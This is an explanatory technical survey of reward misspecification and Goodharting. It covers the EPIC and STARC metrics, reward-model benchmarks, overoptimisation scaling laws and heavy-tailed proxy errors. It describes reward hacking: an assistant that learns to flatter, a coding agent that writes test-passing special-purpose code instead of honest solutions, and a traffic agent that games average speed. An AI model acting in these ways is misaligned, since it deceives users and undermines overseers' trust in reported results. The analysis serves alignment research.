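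### EPIC, the earlier metric

STARC builds on EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed EPIC as an alternative to training a policy on a learned reward and observing how the policy behaves. If the policy behaves badly, that test can't show whether the reward or the training was at fault. A bad reward can also pass the test if it shares an optimum with the true reward in the test environment but not after deployment.

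EPIC removes shaping by subtracting averages over chosen distributions of states and actions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). If the coverage distribution weights the three answers equally, EPIC also gives 0.20 and 0.40 in the running example.

Computing EPIC does not require knowing how the environment responds to actions, and its regret bound carries over to new environments. The coverage distribution must give enough weight to every transition that the optimal policies for the two rewards make. The regret bound is 16K|R|/(1 − γ) times the distance, where |R| is the size of the true reward and K grows as the distribution gives those transitions less weight. Even with K = 1, |R| = 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 160.

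Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC does not bound the loss as a share of what a policy could gain, and that it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank policies identically. They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the STARC metric built with the same norms. However, a STARC distance applies to only one environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable for any metric that gives a lower bound on regret, because where actions have no effect, every policy has zero regret, however different the rewards.

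### Correlation under a reference policy

A measure that is easier to estimate is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions a reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) takes this measure from Laidlaw et al. A designer can estimate the correlation by sampling the behaviour of the system already in use and asking someone to score the samples.

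Under a policy that gives each answer equal probability, the correlation in the running example is the cosine of the angle, 0.92 in case one and 0.68 in case two. If the reference policy instead flatters with probability 0.01 and chooses each of the other answers with probability 0.495, the correlation in case two rises to 0.99, though neither reward has changed. It rises because the two rewards disagree most about flattery, which this policy almost never chooses.

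| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Projected angle | 22.7° | 47.5° |
| Worst loss without a lower rating, as a share of the range | 38% | 71% |
| Correlation, all answers equally likely | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Correlation, flattery with probability 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

If the reference policy never flattered, the correlation would be exactly 1 in both cases, however much harm flattery did, because only accuracy and silence would be compared and both rewards are higher for accuracy. With the true values of accuracy and silence from case two, the angle could then be anywhere from 0 to almost 127 degrees, depending on the true value of flattery, while the correlation stayed at 1. Shaping can also change the correlation without changing any ranking, because the correlation is calculated without first removing shaping.

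Gleave and colleagues built a reward that exposes the same weakness in EPIC. In their maze, an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. The "Mirage" reward equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. When coverage came from random movement, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a reward learned by regression, at 0.036. But policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, against −5.5 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true reward. Coverage that mixed random movement with an expert's routes included the remote spot more often and raised Mirage's distance to 0.397.

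A high correlation is evidence that the proxy tracks the true reward on behaviour that is common under the reference policy. This evidence is still useful for methods that penalise a policy for moving away from the reference policy.

### Low test error and high regret

Developers usually judge a learned reward model by its error on test data, a measure with the same weakness. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and co-authors, shows that a reward model can have a low test error and still allow a policy with high regret.

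A learned reward can have a small test error even when a bad policy maximises it. Here, the test error is the average difference between the learned and true rewards, divided by the true reward's range. Suppose the states and actions that a bad policy visits make up less than a fraction ε of the test data. If a learned reward gives those states and actions the highest possible reward and is correct everywhere else, its test error is below ε, and the bad policy maximises it. For example, suppose 1 per cent of the test answers are flattering, and a reward model learns the true values of case two except that it gives flattery 6 instead of −1. Its test error is 0.07 on a range of 9, or 0.8 per cent. An assistant that maximises this reward always flatters, which loses 6 of the 9 points between the best and worst policies.

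A low enough test error does rule this out if the data cover every state-action pair. If each pair makes up at least a share p of the data, a test error of ε limits the error on any one pair to ε/p of the reward's range. The regret is then at most 2ε/p of the largest return difference that the reward's range and the discount factor allow. With 1,000 pairs and uniform data, guaranteeing a regret of at most 10 per cent of that difference requires a test error of at most 0.005 per cent. A language model has far more than 1,000 possible answers, so the bound has no practical use there.

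Bounds based on average error can be tighter when actions rarely have nearly equal true rewards. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, in this case, a learned reward with low mean squared error rarely favours a different action from the true reward. But this error covers every action in each state, including actions that may be missing from the training data.

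Regularisation partly solves this problem. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β), where π₀ is the original model and R is the learned reward. A bad answer can dominate only if R overrates it enough to offset its rarity under π₀. If R has an upper bound and β is large enough, answers that are rare enough under π₀ stay rare.

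But for any fixed β, as a bad answer becomes rarer under π₀, the overrating required grows only logarithmically, while the answer's weight in the test data shrinks in proportion to its probability. If the answer has probability q under π₀, a learned reward that exceeds the best true reward by β log(1/q) is enough to give it at least half of the final probability. In case two with β = 1 and q = 0.01, the reward model would have to give flattery a reward of 9.6, and the test error would be 1.2 per cent. At q = 0.000001, the reward would have to be 18.8, but the test error would be only about 0.0002 per cent. So if the penalty is fixed and the learned reward has no upper limit, no positive test error is low enough to guarantee a good policy for every original model.

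Stopping training after a limited time also gives some protection. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simple class of policies, that errors on improbable answers barely affect the result. The guarantee requires the initial probability of those answers to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

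Reward-model benchmarks mostly report ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which the reward model scores the preferred answer highest. One reason to doubt these benchmarks, given in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that training applies the reward model to the current policy's own answers, which may differ a lot from those in the benchmark.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out a justification before choosing between answers. The two scored almost the same on three benchmarks (74.7, 88.5 and 65.1 for RRM-32B; 74.1, 87.9 and 65.2 for Qwen3-14B). They then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

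On the three benchmarks, 37 to 62 per cent of RRM-32B's correct choices were justified by a wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points, against 20 to 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. The comparison shows that similar benchmark scores can precede very different outcomes. It is weaker evidence that faulty reasoning caused the collapse, because the two reward models also differ in other ways, and another language model both wrote the reference justifications and judged whether the reward models' justifications matched them.

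Benchmark results are also weak predictors of policy quality in comparisons of more reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures the rank correlation between benchmark results and the quality of policies trained with PPO, and reports 0.37 for its own benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier ones. Shang and colleagues found that weighting a reward model's mistakes by their likely harm to training usually improves prediction across several model families, but the correlation can still be weak.

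Part of the explanation is that some errors in a reward model speed up learning. In case one, flattery is worth 1 and accuracy 3. If the original model flatters far more often than it answers accurately, training on the true reward can first make it flatter even more and then stall there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave flattery a very low score would be less accurate on a benchmark but would speed up learning. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors exist, and conclude that a reward model's quality also depends on the initial policy and the learning algorithm, which a single score for the reward model leaves out.

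### Estimating the distance in practice

Estimating the angle requires some access to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgement where it is available, even if it is expensive. Otherwise, they suggest reasoning about the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data.

For a chat assistant, a designer could collect several answers to each of many prompts and have experts score them all. She would subtract each prompt's average from the expert scores and from the proxy scores, then compute the correlation between the two sets of differences. The angle whose cosine equals that correlation is her estimate of the distance. Kinds of answer that appear more often in the sample count for more in this estimate, so she should include answers from varied policies, among them some trained hard to maximise the proxy. In an environment with many steps,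 she would also have to estimate V for a fixed policy under each reward.

Noise distorts such estimates. Skalse and colleagues compared rewards for a simulated robot arm, using a distance that runs from 0 to 2. They estimated a distance of 0.90, equivalent to an angle of 53 degrees, for two rewards whose true distance is 0. For a reward and its exact opposite, they got 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order, so they could help a designer choose between proxies. Using 53 degrees as an upper bound when the true angle is 0 would be safe but far too cautious. Underestimating the angle is worse, because a stopping rule that relies on the estimate loses its guarantee.

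The triangle inequality can reduce the work of measuring these distances. Suppose a reference reward is hard to build but within 10 degrees of the true reward. If a proxy that is easier to build is within 15 degrees of the reference, it is within 25 degrees of the true reward. Gleave and colleagues propose this shortcut for EPIC, so that developers build the reference once and then compare many learned rewards with it.

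A sample can miss rare behaviour that training may later make common. An answer with probability 1 in 10,000, for example, has about a 90 per cent chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. Sampling more widely helps only while the scores remain meaningful. EPIC averages over randomly paired states, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that this takes a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. A change in the environment after deployment can also change the angle, because it affects which directions the occupancy measure can move in.

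The experts' scores may themselves be a proxy. Marklund and colleagues construct a small environment where the feedback mixes ends and means. With one choice of parameters, the best policy earns an average true reward of 0.75 per step, while the policy that maximises the best-fitting learned reward earns −1. If the experts' scores mixed ends and means in the same way, the estimated angle would be close to zero.

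## Why the true reward can rise and then fall

During training, the true return can rise for a while and then fall, even though the proxy return keeps rising and the angle between the proxy and the true reward stays the same. This pattern is known as Goodharting, and Karwowski and colleagues explain it with the polytope of occupancy measures.

### From the interior to a face

Every policy is a point in the polytope, and each reward has one direction in which its return rises fastest. Steepest ascent is an idealised training method that always moves in the permitted direction that raises the proxy return most per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to take a roughly similar path, since they also follow gradients.

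Suppose training starts in the interior of the polytope, with a policy that gives every action some probability. No boundary blocks movement there, so steepest ascent follows the proxy's direction. If the angle θ between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees, the true return also rises, at cos θ times its maximum possible rate.

The path can't go on like this for ever, because no action can have a negative probability. When the probability of some action in some state reaches zero, the path has met a face of the polytope. Steepest ascent then turns and follows the face in the direction closest to the proxy's. The proxy return still rises, though more slowly. The true return may keep rising too, but it starts to fall if the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward. The path may turn at many more faces before it reaches a policy that maximises the proxy, and the true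 return can start to fall at any of them.

Early training removes behaviour that scores badly on both the proxy and the true reward. After that, the proxy return can rise only through trade-offs among the remaining behaviours, and these may lower the true return.

### The path in the running example

The assistant starts by giving a flattering answer, an accurate answer or no answer, each with probability one third. The ratings are 3, 2 and −5, so steepest ascent changes the three probabilities in proportion to 3, 2 and −5. When the probability of no answer reaches 0, the probabilities of flattery and accuracy are 8/15 and 7/15. From there, only a shift from accuracy to flattery can raise the average rating, so the path follows the edge of the triangle between them to pure flattery.

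| | Start | Silence runs out | Always flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, accuracy, silence | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 8/15, 7/15, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Proxy return (rating) | 0 | 2.53 | 3 |
| True return, case one | 0 | 1.93 | 1 |
| True return, case two | 0 | 1.80 | −1 |

In both cases the true return peaks at the corner in the path. The first stretch covers 38 per cent of the distance but brings 84 per cent of the gain in ratings. The second stretch brings the other 16 per cent, but loses about half of the true return gained on the first stretch in case one, and more than all of it in case two.

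The angle alone doesn't determine whether the true return rises or falls after the turn. Suppose flattery were really worth 5 to the user, accuracy 0 and silence −5. This true reward is 23.4 degrees from the ratings, slightly more than the 22.7 degrees in case one. But its return rises throughout, from 0 to 2.67 to 5, because the ratings now undervalue flattery instead of overvaluing it.

Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the same mechanism in an environment with two states and two actions, where the polytope is also two-dimensional. They train on two proxies at different distances from the true reward, and the more distant one produces a rise and then a fall, because training on it ends at a different corner. (Their text has the two distances the wrong way round. According to their tables, the proxy they call more distant lies halfway between the true reward and the other proxy.)

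### Why more pressure makes a fall likelier

Let φ be the angle between the current direction of movement and the proxy's own direction. It is zero in the interior and grows when the path turns. Per unit of distance, the true return changes by

|r| (cos θ cos φ + c sin θ sin φ)

where |r| is the length of the projected true reward. The number c lies between −1 and 1. It measures whether the movement and the true reward depart from the proxy's direction on the same side (positive c) or on opposite sides (negative c).

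If θ and φ sum to less than 90 degrees, the first term outweighs the second whatever c is, and the true return must rise. If they sum to more than 90 degrees, the true return can fall, provided c is negative enough. In the running example, c is −1 and φ is 83.4 degrees along the edge, so the sum is 106 degrees in case one and 131 in case two. A stopping rule discussed later uses this threshold.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that, along a path of steepest ascent, the proxy return never rises faster per unit of distance than it did earlier, so φ never shrinks. Suppose one stretch of the path were steeper than the stretch before it. Because the polytope is convex, the policy could have moved in a straight line from the start of the first stretch to the end of the second. This shortcut would gain the same proxy return as the two stretches together over a shorter distance, so it would be steeper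 than the first stretch, and steepest ascent would have followed it instead.

As φ grows, a fall becomes possible with less disagreement between the rewards. With θ at 30 degrees, for example, no fall is possible until φ passes 60 degrees. A fall then requires c to be below −0.46 when φ is 75 degrees, but only below −0.15 when φ is 85 degrees. The formula is symmetric in θ and φ, so a larger angle between the rewards has the same effect as a later stage of training. Even when these conditions are met, a fall isn't certain, and a path can also turn back in a direction that raises the true return.

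### How often it happens in small random environments

To find out how common Goodharting is, Karwowski and colleagues generated environments of four kinds:

- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, where the agent can move or wait and two corners end the episode
- grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where a move next to the edge carries a 50 per cent chance of falling
- environments with 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions and random transition probabilities
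- binary trees 2 to 9 levels deep, where half of the leaves end the episode and the others lead back to the root.

They combined these with four discount factors between 0.5 and 0.99. For each environment they drew two random rewards, usually negative in ordinary states and positive at the goal, and set between 10 and 90 per cent of the values to zero. They used one as the true reward and mixed it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies at a range of angles to the true reward.

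They measured optimisation pressure in two ways. Maximal causal entropy finds the policy that maximises the reward plus α times the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness). Boltzmann rationality chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q\*/α), where Q\* is how good the action would be if the agent acted optimally afterwards. In both, a large α gives a nearly random policy and a small α gives a nearly optimal one, so they define the pressure as e^(−α), which rises from 0 to 1 as α falls.

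The two methods coincide in the running example because it has only one step. Unlike steepest ascent, they begin to favour flattery over accuracy before eliminating silence. The true return therefore peaks lower, at 1.69 in case one and 1.29 in case two, and in case two it also peaks at a lower pressure.

To measure the size of a fall, Karwowski and colleagues rescale the true return so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The normalised drop height is the highest true return at any pressure minus the true return at full pressure. For steepest ascent in the running example, it is 0.13 in case one and 0.31 in case two. An appendix reverses the sign by subtracting the peak from the final value, as did the main text of the paper's first version. That difference can never be positive, but both versions count a drop whenever the measure is above zero, so Karwowski and colleagues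 must have meant peak minus final.

The experiments produced 30,400 data points, counting each pair of rewards once for each measure of pressure, and the true return dropped in 19.3 per cent of them. This figure includes any runs in which the true return fell from the outset, because the drop height is positive for those too. It would probably have been higher with more distant proxies, because larger angles went with larger drops.

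Most of the drops were small, and their number fell roughly exponentially with size. In follow-up experiments that varied one property of the environment at a time, the average drop over all runs, including those without a drop, was at most about 3 per cent of the range between the worst and best policies.

The follow-up experiments agree with the geometric explanation, but the relationships are weak. The correlation between the angle and the drop height was 0.29, so the angle accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation. With closer proxies, the true reward tended to peak later. More patient agents, with discount factors nearer 1, had slightly larger drops. The number of states made no significant difference. Karwowski and colleagues describe the effect of the number of actions as surprisingly significant, but the correlation is only −0.06.

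### What carries over to language models

The central mechanism doesn't require a small environment. When a language model answers a prompt, its expected reward is still linear in the probabilities of its possible answers, and those probabilities can't fall below zero. Three other features of the experiments are harder to apply to language models.

A random policy has a lot of obviously bad behaviour to remove, but a pretrained model has much less. Suppose the assistant starts out silent only 1 per cent of the time and splits the rest equally between flattery and accuracy. In case one, its true return starts at 1.94, rises to 2.00 as steepest ascent removes the remaining silence, and then falls to 1. The true return now falls along almost the whole path, although the rewards and the angle between them have not changed.

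A real training run also doesn't follow steepest ascent through the polytope. It changes parameters that affect the answers to many prompts at once, and the model never gives any answer a probability of exactly zero. The run's direction can therefore differ from the proxy's well before the run gets near a face, so the true return can fall in the interior too. The concavity proof doesn't apply to such a path, so the true return may recover after falling.

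The third difference is that the experiments drew their rewards at random. In a large environment, two random directions are nearly perpendicular. If the proxy's errors were random, c would therefore usually be close to zero, and the true return would fall only when θ or φ was close to 90 degrees. But raters' errors are often systematic. If raters overrate flattery on every subject, a more flattering style raises the ratings and lowers the true value across thousands of prompts. The true return could then fall much further than the averages in random environments suggest. The 19.3 per cent figure shows that Goodharting can occur without a specially designed example, but it isn't an estimate of how often it will occur in language models.

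### Capable agents and sudden transitions

Older evidence comes from systems closer to practical use. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks in four simulators: road traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Their nine proxy rewards had wrong weights, too narrow a scope, or what they call an ontological error, which means using a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time.

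Most of the experiments compared agents trained with networks of different sizes. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward but often less true reward.

| Kind of error | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are too few proxies here to rank the kinds of error by how dangerous they are. But the results show that the true reward can fall even when the proxy tracks it well, since Pan and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between the two in most cases.

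In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average commuting time, because the stopped car never got anywhere.

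This change happened abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call such changes phase transitions and warn that extrapolating from smaller models wouldn't predict them. The polytope may explain them, though the experiments don't test this. As training reaches more of the available policies, the policy with the highest proxy return can switch from one corner to a distant one, where the behaviour is very different but the proxy return is only slightly higher.

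Most of these results come from varying network size rather than optimisation pressure within one run, so they don't directly show the true reward rising and falling during training. The Atari experiment comes closer, because the true reward rose at first and then fell with longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The table counts this proxy among those without a fall because increasing the network's size didn't produce one.

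Whether the true reward falls also depends on which reward Pan and colleagues chose to call true. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it included a political penalty for imposing restrictions before the public could see many infections. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would have preferred the larger networks.

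### Measuring the fall in language models

Tracing the full curve for a language model requires knowing the true value of a very large number of answers, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained the proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels.

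They optimised each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Larger n means more pressure, and there is an exact formula for how far the result is from the original model:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation starts with an answer that scores higher than a share u of the original model's answers. Any of the n draws could be this answer, and the other n − 1 all score lower with probability uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n multiplies the answer's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie.

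The divergence grows very slowly with n. It is 0.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 2, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. OpenAI reported in an explanatory post that, in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach that divergence.

In the running example, the true return also rises and then falls under best-of-n. In case one, the true return is 0 for a single answer, 1.11 for the best of two, 1.33 for the best of three and 1.31 for the best of four, and it then declines towards 1. In case two, it peaks at 0.67 for the best of two and is already negative for the best of five.

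Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed simple curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and A and B for coefficients fitted to the data separately for each method, the gain over the original model was

best-of-n: d (A − B d)

reinforcement learning: d (A − B log d)

Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = A/2B and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Under the second, it peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1). As Gao and colleagues note, the second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

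The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and still fitted when later tested up to n = 60,000. This makes it more credible than a curve fitted to all the data. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models reached higher peaks. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

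The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect from the results in simulators. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This doesn't contradict the simulator results, because Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of pretrained model, whereas Pan and colleagues trained networks in simulators and varied their size by factors of a hundred or more.

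KL divergence isn't a reliable way to compare how hard different methods optimise. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and a policy can also move far from the original in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

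### Why random error isn't enough

It is tempting to explain the fall by saying that training selects for errors in the proxy. This happens, but for simple random errors it only makes the gains smaller than they look. Suppose the proxy score is the true value X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that raising the proxy score by one point then raises the expected true value by

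Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the true value, half of the apparent gain is real. The fraction is always positive, so the true value never falls. (Errors with other distributions can behave differently at very high pressure, as the next section explains.)

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to prefer length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anybody wants. The running example shows that the true return can also fall without unfamiliar answers. A third of the assistant's answers are flattering from the start and the ratings never change, yet the true return still falls once the assistant no longer stays silent. A language model could have both problems. Fresh ratings of the unfamiliar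 answers would correct the first, but more ratings won't help with the second if raters really do prefer flattery.

### Evidence since 2022

The weakest point of the 2022 measurements is that no human judged the answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any difference between the labels and what people want. There is human evidence of a fall for at least summarisation. Pan and colleagues cite a study by Stiennon and co-authors (2020) in which people judged summaries to be worse after too much optimisation against a learned reward. In 2024 Rafailov and co-authors found a similar inverted U without a separate reward model, in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences.

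A newer study, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, fills a gap that Gao and colleagues left, since they had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Its theoretical model treats the true values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

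σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the probability that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K reflects how far a policy can raise the average of a normal variable without moving too far from the original. The limit from M follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

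Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in proportion to log M. The gain grows slowly with extra data. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They optimised against the proxies using best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and by reweighting sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold reward reached. A curve in √(log M) explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks, far more than a curve in M or √M. A curve in log M was much harder to rule out, and it fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. Every proxy received 300 comparisons per prompt, so larger datasets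 covered more prompts, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts.

The new formula gives the best gain available and doesn't predict a fall. In the construction behind the theorem, the proxy is the average true value of each answer given the comparisons. Expected true reward therefore equals expected proxy reward for every policy, so optimising the proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward, which levels off once the policy has used all the information in the data. A fall requires an overconfident proxy, whose scores are further from the average than the data justify. Real reward models can easily be overconfident, because training fits them to the comparisons but doesn't pull their scores back to the average for answers the comparisons give no information about.

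Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, and they also used a reward model in place of people. Their results support the idea that the amount of data limits how far optimisation can usefully go, but they don't show that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning still fits current models and training methods.

### Rewards computed by a program

None of these measurements covers language models trained on rewards that a program computes. The fitted curves may not apply to them, because a fixed set of tests doesn't become less accurate as a learned reward model does when answers stop resembling its training data. The geometric explanation still applies because it holds for any proxy.

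The true value may start to fall on hard problems first. Suppose a coding agent can write either an honest solution or special-purpose code that only passes the tests. On an easy problem both always pass, so they earn the same proxy reward and training doesn't directly favour either. On a hard problem, an honest attempt might pass 30 per cent of the time and the special-purpose code every time. Early training removes programs that don't run, which raises both the test score and the true value. After that, the quickest way to raise the score on hard problems is to move probability from honest attempts to special-purpose code, which lowers the true value there. An average over all problems could hide this for some time, because the agent would still be improving on the easier ones.

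## What very strong optimisation of a proxy leads to

When a proxy's error is independent of the true value and both are normally distributed, harder optimisation always raises the expected true value, but other assumptions give very different results. Researchers have worked out what happens in the limit of very strong optimisation by analysing the proxy's rarest errors, the features it leaves out, and how much information it carries about what the designer wants.

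### Rare but very large errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal, meaning an option's true value, and ξ is the proxy's error. An option could be an answer, a plan or a whole trained network. Optimising in their model means discarding every option whose proxy score falls below a threshold m. Best-of-n sampling is similar, since it keeps roughly the top 1/n of a model's answers. They study how G changes among the remaining options as m rises.

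The result depends heavily on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability P(ξ > x) shrinks as x grows. A distribution has a heavy tail if this probability shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Otherwise its tail is light. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while power laws, in which P(ξ > x) is proportional to x^(−k), have heavy tails. With k = 3, doubling x always divides the probability by eight. For a normal distribution, going from four standard deviations to eight divides it by about 50 billion.

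The table compares two cases. In the middle column, the goal G and the error ξ are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in G. In the right-hand column, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ξ follows a power law, with P(ξ > x) = (0.1/x)³ for x above 0.1. This second proxy looks excellent because its overall correlation with the goal is 0.96.

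| Options kept | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top 5% | 1.46 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 2.57 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 850,000 | 3.48 | 0.53 |

With the power law, the average goal peaks when about 8 per cent of the options remain. For a threshold m above 1.1, the average is m/(2m − 1), which falls as m rises towards one half, the average without any optimisation. To reach a threshold of 10, a perfect option needs an error of at least 9 and a worthless one needs at least 10. Under the power law, the perfect option is only 37 per cent more likely to pass than the worthless one. If the error were normal with variance 1, the perfect option would be about 15,000 times as likely to pass, and the average goal would climb towards 1 as the threshold rose.

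An exponential error is the borderline case. The average goal rises to a plateau, which is 0.90 if the average error is 0.1. For a log-normal error, which is heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results show the goal rising, falling and then rising again, though they have no proof of this pattern. The average goal must eventually return to one half after the second rise, because P(ξ > x) and P(ξ > x + 1) become nearly equal for large enough x under a log-normal distribution too.

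A heavy-tailed error does no such harm if the goal has an even heavier tail. In that case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if both follow power laws, the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining options tends to 1. The highest-scoring options are then exceptionally good by the goal as well.

### Benign, weak and strong cases

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify these cases by the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) mainly uses the expected value of the goal instead, and adds a benign case.

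| Case | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | (not used) | Correlation tends to zero, but the goal tends to its maximum |
| Weak | Correlation close to zero | The goal's average stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Correlation negative | The goal tends to its minimum |

"Strong" therefore means different things in the two papers. A bounded goal with an independent power-law error is a strong case by the 2024 definition, because the correlation becomes negative, but a weak case by the 2025 definition, because the goal returns to its ordinary average rather than its minimum.

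The later definitions are better for judging harm, because the correlation between proxy and goal can fall while the goal keeps rising. In the normal example, which is the benign case, the correlation is 0.71 over all options, 0.30 in the top 1 per cent and 0.19 in the top millionth. It falls only because the remaining options have nearly equal proxy scores, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

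### When the error depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. Suppose the two are jointly normal, with variances a for the goal and b for the error, and covariance c. For large m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half whatever the covariance. Their lemma assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the goal falls by a quarter of a point for every point the proxy gains. But such a proxy correlates negatively with the goal from the start, so anyone who checked it would reject it.

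The outcome can be much worse when the error is heavy-tailed and also depends on the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large errors are more likely for options with a low goal value. The average goal value then falls to zero as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which it falls without limit, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. Worse options have heavier-tailed errors in this case, so the most extreme scores come almost entirely from terrible options. Checking the error's mean and variance separately for good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

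Light tails do not guarantee safety either. In case one of the running example, the ratings overstate the true value of flattery by 2 and understate the other two values by 1. The error never exceeds 2, so its tail is as light as possible, but strong optimisation still lowers the true value because the overrated answer also has the highest rating. The normal examples avoid this problem only because joint normality makes the average goal value a straight-line function of the proxy score.

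### Can anyone measure the tail?

As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. The minimum is the top 14 per cent when the correlation is 0.99 and about the top half when it is 0.9. The rule is very rough. In the power-law example above, it would set the minimum at 30 per cent, although the average goal value is highest when 8 per cent of the options are kept. With normal errors, no minimum is needed.

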